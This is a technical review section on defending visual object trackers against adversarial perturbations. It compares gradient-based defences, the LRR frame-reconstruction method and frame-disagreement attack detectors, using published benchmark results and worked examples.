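The classification half of the loss difference is simpler than it looks. Let $m$ be a candidate's target score minus its background score. Cross-entropy gives a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ if the label is "target" and $\ln(1+e^{m})$ if it is "background", so for a candidate labelled as target

$$L_c(p_c)-L_c(p_c^*)=\ln\frac{1+e^{-m}}{1+e^{m}}=-m$$

For a candidate labelled as background, the difference is $+m$. Lowering the sum therefore raises the scores of candidates near the previous box and lowers all the others. This makes the tracker more confident that the target is still where the last box was, without any comparison to a clean frame.

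A small linear example shows when this helps. Suppose the search region contains the target at place A and some background at place B. One pixel value affects the score of each, and $u$ and $v$ are the changes to those two values in brightness levels:

$$m_A=3+0.2u,\qquad m_B=0.2v$$

If the previous box was at A, then $L_{\text{diff}}=-m_A+m_B$, and its gradient is $-0.2$ for $u$ and $+0.2$ for $v$. The attacker adds the sign of this gradient until the budget of 10 runs out, which gives $u=-10$ and $v=+10$. The defender then takes ten steps with $\beta=5$ and a cap of 0.5. Each product $\beta R$ has size 1, which the cap cuts to 0.5, so the ten steps move each value by 5 levels.

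| Crop | $u$ | $v$ | Score at A | Score at B | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Attacked | −10 | +10 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Defended, previous box at A | −5 | +5 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Defended, previous box at B | −15 | +15 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

When the previous box is correct, the defence undoes half of the perturbation, which is enough for the tracker to pick the target again. In the last row, the tracker has already switched to B. The labels are therefore reversed, so the defence subtracts in the wrong direction and leaves the target further behind than the attack did. The carry-over makes this worse because, with $\gamma=0.5$, the next frame starts with half of the wrong change already in place.

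The gradient in this example also doesn't depend on the perturbation, so a linear tracker would get the same estimate from a clean frame, a frame perturbed by RTAA, and a frame full of random noise. In a real network the gradient does depend on the frame, so the estimate can contain some information about the attack, but the defence doesn't rely on the estimate matching the actual perturbation. Jia and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the defence's gradients are inconsistent with the attack's but find them effective anyway.

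The regression half is less well suited to defence. For small errors the smooth L1 loss is quadratic, and if $d$ is the predicted correction, the gradient of the difference is

$$\sigma^2\big[(d-p_r)-(d-p_r^*)\big]=\sigma^2\,(p_r^*-p_r)$$

The prediction $d$ cancels out, so each step pushes the predicted box away from the random false box, wherever the predicted box is now, and can push it past the correct one. This is a problem for a defender, who has to bring the box to one particular place, but not for an attacker, who can use any wrong place. Drawing a new false box in each step probably makes some of these pushes offset each other.

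### Results on five trackers

Jia and colleagues (2024) tested the defence against their extended version of RTAA. Besides the trackers already described, they used SiamCAR, a Siamese tracker that predicts boxes without preset anchor shapes. The first three columns give success on OTB100. The others give recovered shares, calculated from EAO for VOT2018 and from success for the other datasets.

| Tracker | Clean | Attacked | Defended | OTB100 | UAV123 | LaSOT | VOT2018 |
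|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 | 0.038 | 0.413 | 57% | 52% | 80% | 38% |
| SiamCAR | 0.697 | 0.126 | 0.353 | 40% | 44% | 34% | 13% |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 | 0.131 | 0.420 | 56% | 78% | 31% | 34% |
| DiMP | 0.686 | 0.064 | 0.397 | 54% | 63% | 41% | 35% |
| TransT | 0.689 | 0.164 | 0.384 | 42% | 30% | 33% | 16% |

On OTB100 the defended trackers score between 0.353 and 0.420, roughly half to two-thirds of their clean scores. This is a real recovery, since the attack alone causes a near-total loss of performance. The scores are also better than the 0.340 that plain Gaussian blur gave SiamRPN++ under the same attack, but blur achieves most of this recovery without gradients or access to the tracker.

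The 80% recovery for SiamRPN++ on LaSOT is odd. LaSOT's videos are long, so a wrong box can affect many later frames, and none of the other four trackers recovers more than 41% there. Jia and colleagues don't explain the result.

On VOT2018, restarts help the defence somewhat because each one supplies a correct box and so correct labels. SiamRPN++'s robustness score falls from 1.681 under attack to 0.632 with the defence, compared with 0.234 on clean video. The defence therefore prevents 72% of the tracking failures caused by the attack, but recovers only 38% of the lost EAO. For TransT, it prevents only 30% of the added failures.

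In two ablations on SiamRPN++, both run on OTB100 and UAV123, starting each frame from the previous frame's estimate helped the attack more than it helped the defence. This may be because an attacker can reuse any perturbation that still does damage, while a defender who reuses an estimate also reuses its errors. Using the sign of the gradient made no obvious difference to the attack, but the defence worked better without it. A sign step changes every pixel value by the full amount, even where the gradient is close to zero and its direction means little, whereas truncation barely changes those pixels.

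The defence also has to cope with attacks other than its own mirror image. On OTB100 with SiamRPN++, the 2024 success scores were:

| Attack | Attacked | Defended | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended RTAA | 0.038 | 0.413 | 57% |
| SPARK | 0.473 | 0.620 | 66% |
| CSA | 0.346 | 0.413 | 19% |
| IoU Attack | 0.499 | 0.538 | 20% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the defence protects against gradient-based attacks, in which they include CSA and SPARK, but has limited effect against IoU Attack. The recovered share for CSA is no higher than for IoU Attack, which doesn't support grouping CSA with SPARK. It seems better to separate attacks that follow the tracker's gradient from frame to frame, as RTAA and SPARK do, from those that don't. CSA produces its perturbations with a trained generator, and IoU Attack finds them through random trials.

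Ma, a co-author of both papers, presented a separate defence against IoU Attack in a talk. It passes the frame through four ordinary image filters (mean, median, bilateral and non-local mean) and keeps the one for which the tracker's box best overlaps the previous frame's box. This requires no gradients, but it still uses the previous box as the reference, so it would also tend to reinforce a mistake the tracker has already made.

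### The restored scores in the 2020 paper

The 2020 paper reports much better results for the defence than the 2024 paper does. For RT-MDNet on OTB100, both papers give a success score of 0.643 on clean video and 0.131 under attack. With the defence, the score under attack rises to 0.653 in the 2020 paper and 0.420 in the 2024 paper. The implausible 0.721 for DaSiamRPN also comes from the 2020 experiments.

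The code repository of Jia and colleagues gives a defended precision of 0.589 for RT-MDNet and 0.639 for DaSiamRPN, so neither number is a precision score misreported as success, though both look like it. The 2020 paper does make that mistake with its clean scores.

The 2020 text's scores of 0.653 and 0.721 appear to be ratios of defended to clean success. The repository and the 2024 paper both list RT-MDNet's defended success as 0.420, and dividing that by the clean score of 0.643 gives 0.653. DaSiamRPN's defended success is 0.473, and dividing that by the clean score of 0.655 gives 0.722, which matches 0.721 to within rounding. The 2020 text almost certainly misreports a recovery to 65.3% of the original score as a score of 0.653.

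The two papers' results for RT-MDNet are therefore consistent, and the defence didn't get weaker between them. The recovered shares in the 2020 experiments are 56% for RT-MDNet and 70% for DaSiamRPN. These are respectable, but they don't support the 2020 abstract's claim that the defence eliminates the large performance drops. The 2024 abstract makes the more cautious claim that it restores performance "to some extent".

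### A rerun with different results

Chen and colleagues reran the defence on SiamRPN++ with the code from the official repository, as a comparison for their own method. Precision on OTB100 in percent, before and after adding the defence, was:

| Attack | Jia and colleagues (2024) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RTAA (extended version in 2024) | 3.3 → 53.5 | 32.7 → 76.5 |
| SPARK | 57.5 → 75.2 | 69.8 → 60.6 |
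| CSA | 48.9 → 58.8 | 47.2 → 31.6 |
| IoU Attack | 64.4 → 72.4 | 75.9 → 56.1 |

In the rerun, the defence recovers 75% of the precision lost under RTAA, more than resizing to half size or any of the fine-tuned trackers did in the same experiments. Under the other three attacks it makes tracking worse, whereas the 2024 paper reports a gain under all three.

Chen and colleagues found a pattern similar to the OTB100 results when they repeated the test on VOT2019, UAV123 and NFS30, a set of 100 videos at 30 frames per second. The defence helped against RTAA on all three. Against the other three attacks, it lowered the score in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and test set, counting OTB100, although the drop under SPARK on VOT2019 was only 0.001. The exception was SPARK on UAV123, where precision rose from 40.8 to 47.2.

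Differences in attack strength can't explain much of this. RTAA was much weaker in the rerun, but both groups found that the defence works against it. Under CSA, precision without the defence was almost the same in both experiments (48.9 and 47.2), yet the defence raised it in one and lowered it in the other.

The defence's hand-set parameters are a more likely cause. Jia and colleagues (2024) chose the step parameters empirically, with different values for different attacks, and they list having to set weights by hand for each tracker as a limitation. The only code announced in the repository is for DaSiamRPN. Chen and colleagues had to apply the defence to SiamRPN++, which has a much deeper backbone, and they don't report retuning anything.

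A badly scaled $\beta$ could do a lot of damage. Suppose $\beta=10$ and the cap is 0.5. Two pixels with gradients of 0.04 and 0.002 then move by 0.4 and 0.02 levels, so the defence mostly changes the pixel that matters. If another tracker's gradients are 50 times larger, the products become 20 and 1, and the cap cuts both to 0.5. The truncated step then becomes the sign step, which did worse in the ablation. Gradients that are too small would be safer, because the defence would do almost nothing. The rerun's large drops look more like the result of gradients that are too large, though nobody has published the gradient sizes that would confirm it.

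The shared loss explains the good result under RTAA, which poor scaling alone does not. RTAA and the defence push the same scores in opposite directions, and according to the published algorithm both take their labels from the tracker's previous box, so an error in that box affects both. In the two-place example, an RTAA attacker whose labels put the target at B would lower the score at B, and the defence would still cancel half of the change. Wrong labels therefore harm the defence less under RTAA than under other attacks. There is a hint of this cancellation in the rerun, because on OTB100 the defended tracker did better under RTAA than on clean video, where it reached only 72.0.

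CSA is close to the worst case for a defence that relies on the previous box. CSA shrinks the box, and the defence treats the shrunken box as correct in the next frame. Fewer candidates then count as target, and the defence lowers the scores of candidates that still cover parts of the real object. IoU Attack also gives the defence poor labels from the start, because it searches for boxes that overlap poorly with earlier ones.

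None of this invalidates the 2024 gains against CSA and IoU Attack. With parameters chosen for the attack, the defence may well correct the first few frames reliably enough to keep the previous box accurate, which keeps the labels accurate too. But in practice a defender doesn't know which attack is coming and can't choose the parameters to match. Tuning the defence for SiamRPN++ and then testing that one fixed setting against all four attacks would show how much of the 2024 gain remains. That test would still leave out attacks that take the defence into account, as both sets of experiments did.

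## Rebuilding a frame from earlier frames and the target's category

The gradient-based defence takes its labels from the box predicted in the previous frame. The pixels in earlier frames can also help, because they usually show much the same scene as the current frame. Wang and colleagues point out that most defences process each frame on its own. Chen and colleagues' defence, LRR (language-driven resamplable continuous representation), instead rebuilds each search region from five consecutive frames and a text label for the target, then passes the result to an unchanged tracker.

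### Repairing a pixel from its neighbours

The side of a car has nearly the same colour across several pixels and usually looks much the same a thirtieth of a second later. A perturbation is less regular across pixels and frames. Suppose a pixel has a true brightness of 120 in five consecutive frames, and an attack randomly raises or lowers it by 10 in each. If the five values are 130, 110, 130, 130 and 110, their average is 122. Over many pixels, the typical error of such an average is $10/\sqrt5\approx4.5$ levels, less than half the size of the perturbation.

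Averaging neighbouring pixels within one frame also weakens the perturbation, but it blurs edges. Averaging across frames keeps edges sharp only while nothing moves. A trained network can do better than a fixed average if it learns which neighbours to rely on.

DISCO, the purifier that Chen and colleagues adapted from image classification, works within a single image. In *DISCO*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) hypothesize that perturbed images lie just outside the set of natural images. They argue that a network can move small patches back into that set without the much harder task of modelling whole images.

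DISCO computes 64 features for every pixel. It predicts the colour at a point from the features in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood and the point's exact position, so it can predict a colour anywhere in the image, including between pixels.

Ho and Vasconcelos trained DISCO on 50,000 pairs of images, each a clean image and a copy perturbed with PGD. The loss was the absolute difference between the predicted and clean colours.

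The perturbed copies are essential. In *IRAD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of training a similar network, which they put in front of a classifier under attack. The classifier got 76.7% of the attacked images right when the network was trained on PGD-perturbed images, 24.4% when it was trained on random noise, and 0.2% or less when it was trained to copy clean images, enlarge small ones or fill in missing parts. The network therefore has to learn what perturbations look like, because predicting a pixel from its neighbours doesn't remove them by itself.

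### From one frame to five

LRR extends DISCO's idea to video with a network called STIR (spatial-temporal implicit representation). The direct way to do this is to predict the colour at a point $p$ from every neighbour $q$ in space and time:

$$\hat c(p)=\sum_{q}\omega_q\,f\big(z_q,\ \text{dist}(p,q)\big)$$

Here $z_q$ holds the features at $q$, $f$ is a small network, and the weights $\omega_q$ depend on how close $q$ is to $p$. With a $K\times K$ neighbourhood in each of $N$ frames, each pixel requires $NK^2$ evaluations of $f$.

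Chen and colleagues split the calculation into two steps. The first handles space. At each of the $K^2$ neighbouring positions, a network takes the features from all $N$ frames together, and the weighted sum gives one colour per frame:

$$(c_1,\dots,c_N)=\sum_{q}\omega_q\,f_{\text{sp}}\big(z_q^{1},\dots,z_q^{N},\ \text{dist}(p,q)\big)$$

The second step handles time. It combines the $N$ colours according to how far each frame is from the current one, which is frame $N$:

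$$\hat c=\sum_{\tau=1}^{N}\omega_\tau\,f_{\text{tp}}\big(c_\tau,\ N-\tau\big)$$

This takes $K^2+N$ evaluations, so for a 3 × 3 neighbourhood and five frames the number falls from 45 to 14. Computation falls by somewhat less, because each evaluation in the space step has to process features from five frames. The time step uses only colours, but the space step has already combined features from all the frames, so the split probably loses little.

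### Choosing a label and shifting the samples

The other half of LRR uses the template. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, compares the template with a list of possible categories, such as "dog" or "car". LRR keeps the numerical representation of the best match. A second network, LResampleNet, combines this text representation with the features of each pixel and outputs a shift in position. STIR then predicts the colour at the shifted point:

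$$\hat I_t(x,y)=\text{STIR}(x+\Delta x,\ y+\Delta y,\ t)$$

The shifts are meant to break up the perturbation while keeping the target recognisable. For example, if a perturbation alternates between +10 and −10 from one pixel to the next, a half-pixel shift with simple interpolation averages neighbouring values and cancels it. A shift of exactly one pixel only moves the pattern.

Cao and colleagues shifted every sample by 1.5 pixels in both directions, which put it halfway between pixels. When they blended the surrounding pixels, a classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 42.3%. When they copied the nearest pixel instead, it reached only 0.9%. The benefit of a uniform shift therefore comes from the blending, which is a mild blur. As blurring usually does, it also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 94.8% to 85.2%. A learned network can in principle blend more where the perturbation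 is strong and less where the detail matters.

In *ResampleTrack*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a tracking defence that uses only resampling. They found that even simple shifts made trackers more robust. They then trained a network to choose the shifts for each frame and tested the defence against six attacks.

### Training on perturbed clips

To train LRR, Chen and colleagues took five consecutive frames from a video and a template from another frame of the same video. They perturbed the five frames with FGSM, computed against SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone. They then trained the network to reproduce the clean version of the current frame, using a loss that compared only pixel colours. Adding a loss that matched the rebuilt frame's features to the template's brought no clear benefit.

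The training set had about 490,000 examples from two video collections and one collection of photographs. Chen and colleagues turned each photograph into a short clip by shifting it at random. They trained STIR and LResampleNet separately because training them together gave poor results.

LRR was not trained on any of the four attacks in its main tests, which makes those tests harder than MUNet's. RTAA is still very similar to FGSM, which was used in training, because both follow the sign of the tracker's gradient. IoU Attack uses no gradients, so it is the best check on whether LRR has learned more than the texture of gradient-based perturbations.

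### Results against four attacks

On OTB100, LRR brought the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 to between 85.3% and 89.4% under every attack:

| Defence | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| DISCO | 86.0 | 86.3 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| LRR | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

LRR also beats resizing when the resizing ratio is chosen for each attack after seeing the results. It leads by 6.6 points under RTAA, 5.0 under IoU Attack, 3.4 under CSA and 1.2 under SPARK. LRR runs at about 25 frames per second.

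The next table gives the recovered shares for DISCO and LRR, calculated from precision on OTB100 and UAV123 and from EAO on VOT2019.

| Attack | OTB100, DISCO → LRR | VOT2019, DISCO → LRR | UAV123, DISCO → LRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA | 91% → 92% | 83% → 89% | 93% → 95% |
| IoU Attack | 17% → 61% | 30% → 52% | 60% → 90% |
| CSA | 82% → 95% | 61% → 79% | 95% → 107% |
| SPARK | 74% → 90% | 85% → 96% | 91% → 99% |

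DISCO recovers nearly as much as LRR under RTAA. The gap between them is largest under IoU Attack, the attack that resizing, JPEG compression and DiffPure handled worst. LRR is still weak against IoU Attack in some settings. For example, it recovers only 29% of the lost EAO with the smaller MobileNetV2 backbone on VOT2019.

The 107% means that the defended tracker did better under CSA than the undefended tracker did on clean video. On OTB100, LRR also scores higher under CSA and SPARK than on clean video. Its training may explain this. Chen and colleagues describe adding perturbations to the training clips but don't mention leaving any clean, so on clean video LRR may correct for perturbations that aren't there. Adding clean clips to the training set would be an easy way to test this.

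The abstract reports an improvement of around 90% on UAV123, which appears to be the average relative gain over four attacks and two backbones. One of the eight gains is 251%, because SPARK had lowered the MobileNetV2 tracker's precision to 22.5%. The recovered shares are also high.

All four attacks were non-adaptive.

### Longer videos and a transformer tracker

LaSOT's long videos are a harder test. Chen and colleagues report the following precision for the ResNet-50 tracker, whose clean score is 48.8:

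| Attack | No defence | LRR | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA | 20.5 | 46.3 | 91% |
| IoU Attack | 39.6 | 46.5 | 75% |
| CSA | 17.5 | 45.3 | 89% |
| SPARK | 19.6 | 48.5 | 99% |

These shares are about as high as on the shorter videos, so the remaining errors show no sign of building up. The main exception among the larger test sets is SPARK on TrackingNet, which has 511 videos. LRR recovers only 64% of the lost precision there, although SPARK is one of the easier attacks to remove elsewhere. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this result.

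LRR also worked on ToMP-50, a transformer tracker, although LRR was trained on perturbations from SiamRPN++. It recovered at least 98% of the performance lost to the RTAA attack on all three datasets. On OTB100, RTAA lowered precision from 90.1 to 61.8, and LRR raised it to 90.0. On UAV123, LRR raised precision from 58.5 to 88.0, compared with a clean score of 88.2. On VOT2019, it raised EAO from 0.337 to 0.552, compared with a clean score of 0.556.

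AADN, by contrast, lost most of its benefit on new trackers. LRR's training loss may help it transfer, because it rewards restoring clean pixels, which any tracker can use. But the AADN test used IoU Attack, while the ToMP-50 test used only RTAA, which even the single-frame DISCO nearly undoes on SiamRPN++. Testing LRR on ToMP-50 against IoU Attack would make the comparison fairer.

### What the extra frames, resampling and text contribute

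LRR combines several ideas, and Chen and colleagues tested versions with only some of them. Put in order, their results for OTB100 precision with ResNet-50 show what each part adds:

| Version | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| STIR, one frame | 86.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 |
| STIR, five frames | 88.1 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 87.7 |
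| With resampling, no text | 88.1 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| With resampling and text (LRR) | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 |

Rebuilding a single frame accounts for most of the points that LRR gains: 52.2 of 54.2 under RTAA, 35.4 of 42.2 under CSA, and 15.7 of 19.5 under SPARK. One-frame STIR scores within 1.5 points of DISCO in every column, as expected, since the two networks are built on the same idea.

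The extra frames help most under IoU Attack, where they add 5.3 of LRR's 9.4 points. Four more frames also raise precision on clean video by 1.6 points, so some of that gain isn't specific to the attack. But the gap between clean and attacked video shrinks under IoU Attack, from 7.8 points with one frame to 4.1 with five. Under RTAA, the gap grows slightly, from 1.6 to 2.2.

On VOT2019, using five frames instead of one raises EAO by 0.031 on clean video but by only 0.007 to 0.023 under attack. The extra frames therefore seem to help on this benchmark mainly by making the picture sharper or more stable, which partly offsets the damage that purification does.

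Resampling without text adds between 0.1 and 0.4 points on OTB100. Chen and colleagues averaged three trials but did not report how much the results varied, so gains this small could be due to chance. With MobileNetV2 on VOT2019, resampling without text lowered EAO under IoU Attack from 0.163 to 0.151. Learned resampling helped more in Cao and colleagues' classifier experiments, where it raised accuracy under attack from 84.6% to 89.7%.

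Adding the text improves results by 3.4 points under CSA, 1.5 under SPARK, and less than one under RTAA and IoU Attack. CSA directly lowers the target's classification score, so information about what the target is may help most there. The gain under CSA also appears on UAV123 (2.0 points) and with MobileNetV2 on OTB100 (2.8 points), so it is probably real. But these gains are modest for what Chen and colleagues present as a major contribution. In one of their illustrations, text raises the overlap with the true box from 57.86 to 90.93, which is far from typical.

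The comparison also does not show why the text helps. LResampleNet with text has an extra input, which may improve the network regardless of the text's meaning. Giving every video the same label would separate the effect of the meaning from the effect of the extra input.

### Perturbing every frame in the same way

LRR doesn't need clean earlier frames to work. Chen and colleagues tested it against attacks that perturb frame after frame, so the earlier frames that STIR uses were perturbed too.

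They did not test an identical perturbation in every frame. If a perturbation changes each pixel by $a$ and has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two frames, the typical error after averaging $N$ frames is

$$a\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

With $a=10$ and $N=5$, the error is 4.5 levels when the perturbations are unrelated, 7.7 when $\rho=0.5$, and 10 when the perturbations are identical, in which case averaging over time does not reduce the error.

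SPARK gives some indirect evidence about whether LRR could withstand an identical perturbation in every frame, because it builds each frame's perturbation on earlier ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SPARK took ten gradient steps on every 30th frame and two on each of the others, so neighbouring perturbations were probably similar. LRR still recovered 90% of the lost precision on OTB100. One-frame STIR, which doesn't use earlier frames, recovered 73%. This suggests that LRR could withstand an identical perturbation mainly through what it does within each frame.

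The network could do worse with five frames than with one when the perturbation is the same in every frame. A real texture looks the same from frame to frame, so the network may have learned to treat repeated patterns as part of the scene. It would then preserve the perturbation.

Using a fixed perturbation would weaken the attack. Guo and colleagues argue that one universal perturbation is often ineffective in tracking, because every video has its own template. Jia and colleagues (2024) found that a fixed perturbation took about nine times as long as a recomputed one to make SiamRPN++ lose the target completely. An attacker could instead compute a fixed perturbation for one video, but nobody has reported trying that against LRR.

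Keeping a history can also prolong an attack. *See No Evil* (Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque, 2025) attacks multi-object trackers that follow whatever matches a written description. One of these trackers stores features from past frames, and a corrupted entry affects its decisions until it drops out of the store. In LRR, a perturbed frame stays among the five inputs for four more frames, or about 0.13 seconds at 30 frames per second. STIR takes the original incoming frames as input, not its reconstructions, so a bad reconstruction doesn't become an input to the next one.

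### Fast motion and occlusion

LRR has no separate step that estimates how objects move. If a target moves 10 pixels per frame within the search region, it is 40 pixels from its current position in the oldest of the five frames, which may show only background at the target's current coordinates. The network may be able to handle small movements because the encoder's features cover more than a single pixel, and the shifted photographs in the training set provide some examples of motion. But shifting a photograph moves the target and background together, whereas a real target usually moves against its background.

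Chen and colleagues did not separate fast targets from slow ones, but they came closest with a test on 100 high-speed videos at 30 and 240 frames per second. The five frames cover about 133 milliseconds at the lower rate and 17 at the higher one, so objects move much further between frames at the lower rate.

With ResNet-50, LRR lowers clean precision by 3.9 points at 30 frames per second and by 1.3 at 240, as one would expect if motion between frames harms the reconstruction. With MobileNetV2, the loss is smaller at 30 frames per second (1.4 points) than at 240 (2.3 points). Under attack at 30 frames per second, the ResNet-50 tracker recovers between 75% and 97% of its lost precision with LRR. Ordinary motion evidently doesn't hinder LRR much, though very fast motion still could. Changing the frame rate also changes how hard the tracking itself is, so these comparisons don't isolate the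 effect of motion on the reconstruction.

Occlusion is harder to judge because Chen and colleagues give no separate scores for occluded targets. When a lorry passes in front of the target, the earlier frames still show the target and the current one shows the lorry. A network that relied too much on the earlier frames would add traces of the target to the lorry, and the tracker might lock on to them. When the target reappears, the earlier frames show the lorry, and the network could draw it over the target. The training loss discourages both errors because it compares the rebuilt frame with the clean current frame, including any object in front of the target, but we can only infer whether this is enough under attack.

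The paper shows an example in which the target is missing from the frame. LResampleNet barely moves the sampling points, and the rebuilt frame looks much like the clean one. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and a partly hidden target may be more confusing than an absent one.

### A wrong text label

CLIP chooses the target's category from a predefined list. If the target is a forklift and the list has no forklifts, the best match might be "truck", which probably does little harm. But a small or blurred target could get a completely wrong label. CLIP also picks only one category, so when two are nearly tied, a faint perturbation of the template could change which one it picks. Because the label comes from the template, a wrong one would probably last for the whole video.

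The effect of a wrong label has not been measured. The version without text scores between 84.4 and 87.8 under the four attacks, but a wrong label could lower the score further. LResampleNet learned its shifts with labels that were presumably mostly right, so a wrong one could lead to worse shifts than no label. Even a correct label such as "dog" doesn't help tell the target from another dog in the frame.

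Rerunning LRR with labels swapped between videos would directly test whether the content of the label matters. If precision under CSA fell below 86.0, the score of the version without text, wrong labels would be harmful. If it stayed near 89.4, the content would hardly matter, and most of the benefit now credited to language would come from elsewhere in the network.

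## Detecting an attack from disagreement between frames

LRR uses earlier frames to repair the current one. A detector makes similar comparisons, but only to check for an attack. It raises an alarm without improving the bounding box, so its value depends on how the tracking system responds to the alarm.

The simplest response is to ignore the frame and keep the last box, perhaps moving it at its recent speed, which can bridge a short attack. But if the target moves 10 pixels per frame within SiamRPN++'s 255-pixel search region, it leaves a stationary region after about 13 frames, less than half a second of video. The system can also switch to a second branch, such as a tracker that works on filtered frames. A drone can stop following and hover until an operator marks the target again. Hovering protects the drone, but it lets an attacker who only wants to escape do so by triggering the detector.

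### Signals a detector can check

A target's box normally moves smoothly and changes size gradually, so a sudden jump is suspicious. A better check allows for the target's motion. If $c_t$ is the centre of the box in frame $t$ and the target keeps its speed, the error of the prediction is

$$e_t=\big\|c_t-(2c_{t-1}-c_{t-2})\big\|$$

Suppose the target moves 3 pixels to the right per frame and an attack drags the box one extra pixel per frame. In the first attacked frame, the box moves 4 pixels when the prediction was 3, an error of one pixel. From then on the prediction is also 4, so the error is zero. After 60 frames the box is 60 pixels off, but the check has detected only a single one-pixel error. A Kalman filter, which combines such predictions with the tracker's latest output, also gradually adopts the false speed. Xie and colleagues note that an earlier attack on trackers already accounted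 for Kalman filters.

These checks have no evidence except the boxes, which the attacker controls. To get a second opinion, a detector can run the tracker on two versions of the same frame and compare the results:

$$\text{alarm if}\quad \text{IoU}\big(b(x),\,b(h(x))\big)<\tau$$

Here $b$ is the predicted box, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $h$ is a processing step, such as a filter or a prediction of the frame from earlier ones. The step has to disrupt the perturbation without degrading the picture much. If the perturbation survives, both boxes can be wrong in the same way, and the attack goes undetected. Degrading the picture too much makes the boxes disagree on clean video as well.

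### AdvIT and predicted frames

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, built such a detector for other video tasks: labelling every pixel, estimating human poses, detecting objects and recognising actions. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate the optical flow, meaning how far each part of the picture has moved, between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. Move the earlier frame's pixels along that flow to make a "pseudo frame", a prediction of what the current frame should look like. A little random noise in the flow makes the result harder for an attacker to anticipate.
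3. Run the network on the pseudo frame and the real one, and measure how far the outputs disagree.

For object detection, AdvIT takes each box found in the pseudo frame, finds the box in the real frame that overlaps it most, and averages these overlaps. A single-object tracker outputs one box per frame, so this average reduces to the IoU in the formula above.

The method can detect attacks even when the earlier frames are also perturbed. Xiao and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked frame shows more disagreement than a random clean one. Against an attack on the boxes around people, AUC was 99% with one clean earlier frame and 97% when that frame was also perturbed. With five earlier frames, it was 100% in both cases. Warping probably disrupts an old perturbation because its pattern no longer lines up with the pixels as the attacker computed.

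Larger perturbations were harder to detect. As the perturbation limit rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels, the AUC for detecting attacks on object detection fell from 98.3% to 83.5% with one earlier frame, and from 99.9% to 95.2% with five.

Detecting attacks on a tracker would be harder than these numbers suggest. The attacks in those tests tried to change the output drastically, such as by giving every pixel a wrong label, but an attack on a tracker can work through small offsets that add up over many frames. Shifting a 100-pixel-wide box sideways by 5 pixels leaves an IoU of 95/105, or 0.90, and an imperfect flow estimate could easily cause that much disagreement on clean video. Xiao and colleagues also computed each frame's perturbation independently in these tests, whereas RTAA and SPARK carry theirs over from frame to frame.

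*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that AdvIT offers no way to defend the video once it has detected an attack. The same paper describes a later system that also repairs the video by rebuilding perturbed frames from clean neighbouring frames, which only works if the attacker leaves some of those neighbours clean.

### Comparing a frame with a simulated attack

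The two single-object tracking defences in the embodied-AI survey by Li and colleagues both detect attacks by comparison. One is a drone system from 2024, which Jia, Li and Yuan, in *A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*, built around SiamRPN++. It combines a detector with a repair network, and compares each search region with a cleaned version and with a simulated attack:

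1. A U-Net reconstructs the search region. The tracker always receives this reconstruction, whether or not there is an alarm.
2. A second U-Net takes the reconstruction and turns it into an "adversarial reference", an imitation of what the region would look like under attack. Backgrounds and targets keep changing, so the system needs a new reference for every frame.
3. The first layer of a ResNet-50 extracts features from the original input, the reconstruction and the reference. The system then measures how similar the input is to the reconstruction ($s_1$) and to the reference ($s_2$), on a scale where 1 means identical.
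4. If at least one similarity is 0.9 or lower, the system raises an alarm when $s_2$ is larger than $s_1$. If both exceed 0.9, it raises one only when $s_2-s_1\ge 0.04$.

The extra margin is needed because clean frames often resemble both versions. On the validation videos, 89% of clean frames had both similarities above 0.9, and 32% of them were slightly closer to the adversarial reference, by 0.01 on average. Without the margin, all of these would have caused false alarms. Among attacked frames with both similarities above 0.9, nearly all were closer to the adversarial reference, by 0.05 on average. Of the five margins that Jia, Li and Yuan tried, 0.04 gave the best balance. Because this is close to the average gap for attacked frames, an attack that narrowed the gap only a little could often go undetected.

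They tested the system on Ad²Attack and on a stronger variant of their own. When the attack covered every frame after the first, the results were:

| Attack | Test set | Success: clean / attacked / reconstructed | Recovered share | Attacked frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad²Attack | UAVTrack112 | 0.630 / 0.361 / 0.596 | 87% | 91.2% |
| Ad²Attack | UAV123 | 0.597 / 0.373 / 0.562 | 84% | 92.8% |
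| Ad²Attack | UAVDT | 0.609 / 0.338 / 0.588 | 92% | 88.8% |
| Stronger variant | UAVTrack112 | 0.630 / 0.149 / 0.589 | 91% | 94.8% |
| Stronger variant | UAV123 | 0.597 / 0.183 / 0.561 | 91% | 94.2% |
| Stronger variant | UAVDT | 0.609 / 0.132 / 0.572 | 92% | 95.4% |

Jia, Li and Yuan report that tracking under attack kept 97.4% of its original precision and 96.3% of its original success, averaged over these tests and others in which the attack covered half of each video. This robustness comes entirely from the reconstruction, because the alarm does not change the tracker's input.

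The headline detection rate of 98.9% covers only frames in which the attack lowered the predicted box's overlap with the true box by at least 10% compared with clean tracking. The average over all attacked frames is about 93%, so most of the misses are frames where the attack had little effect. The reconstruction still cleans the missed frames.

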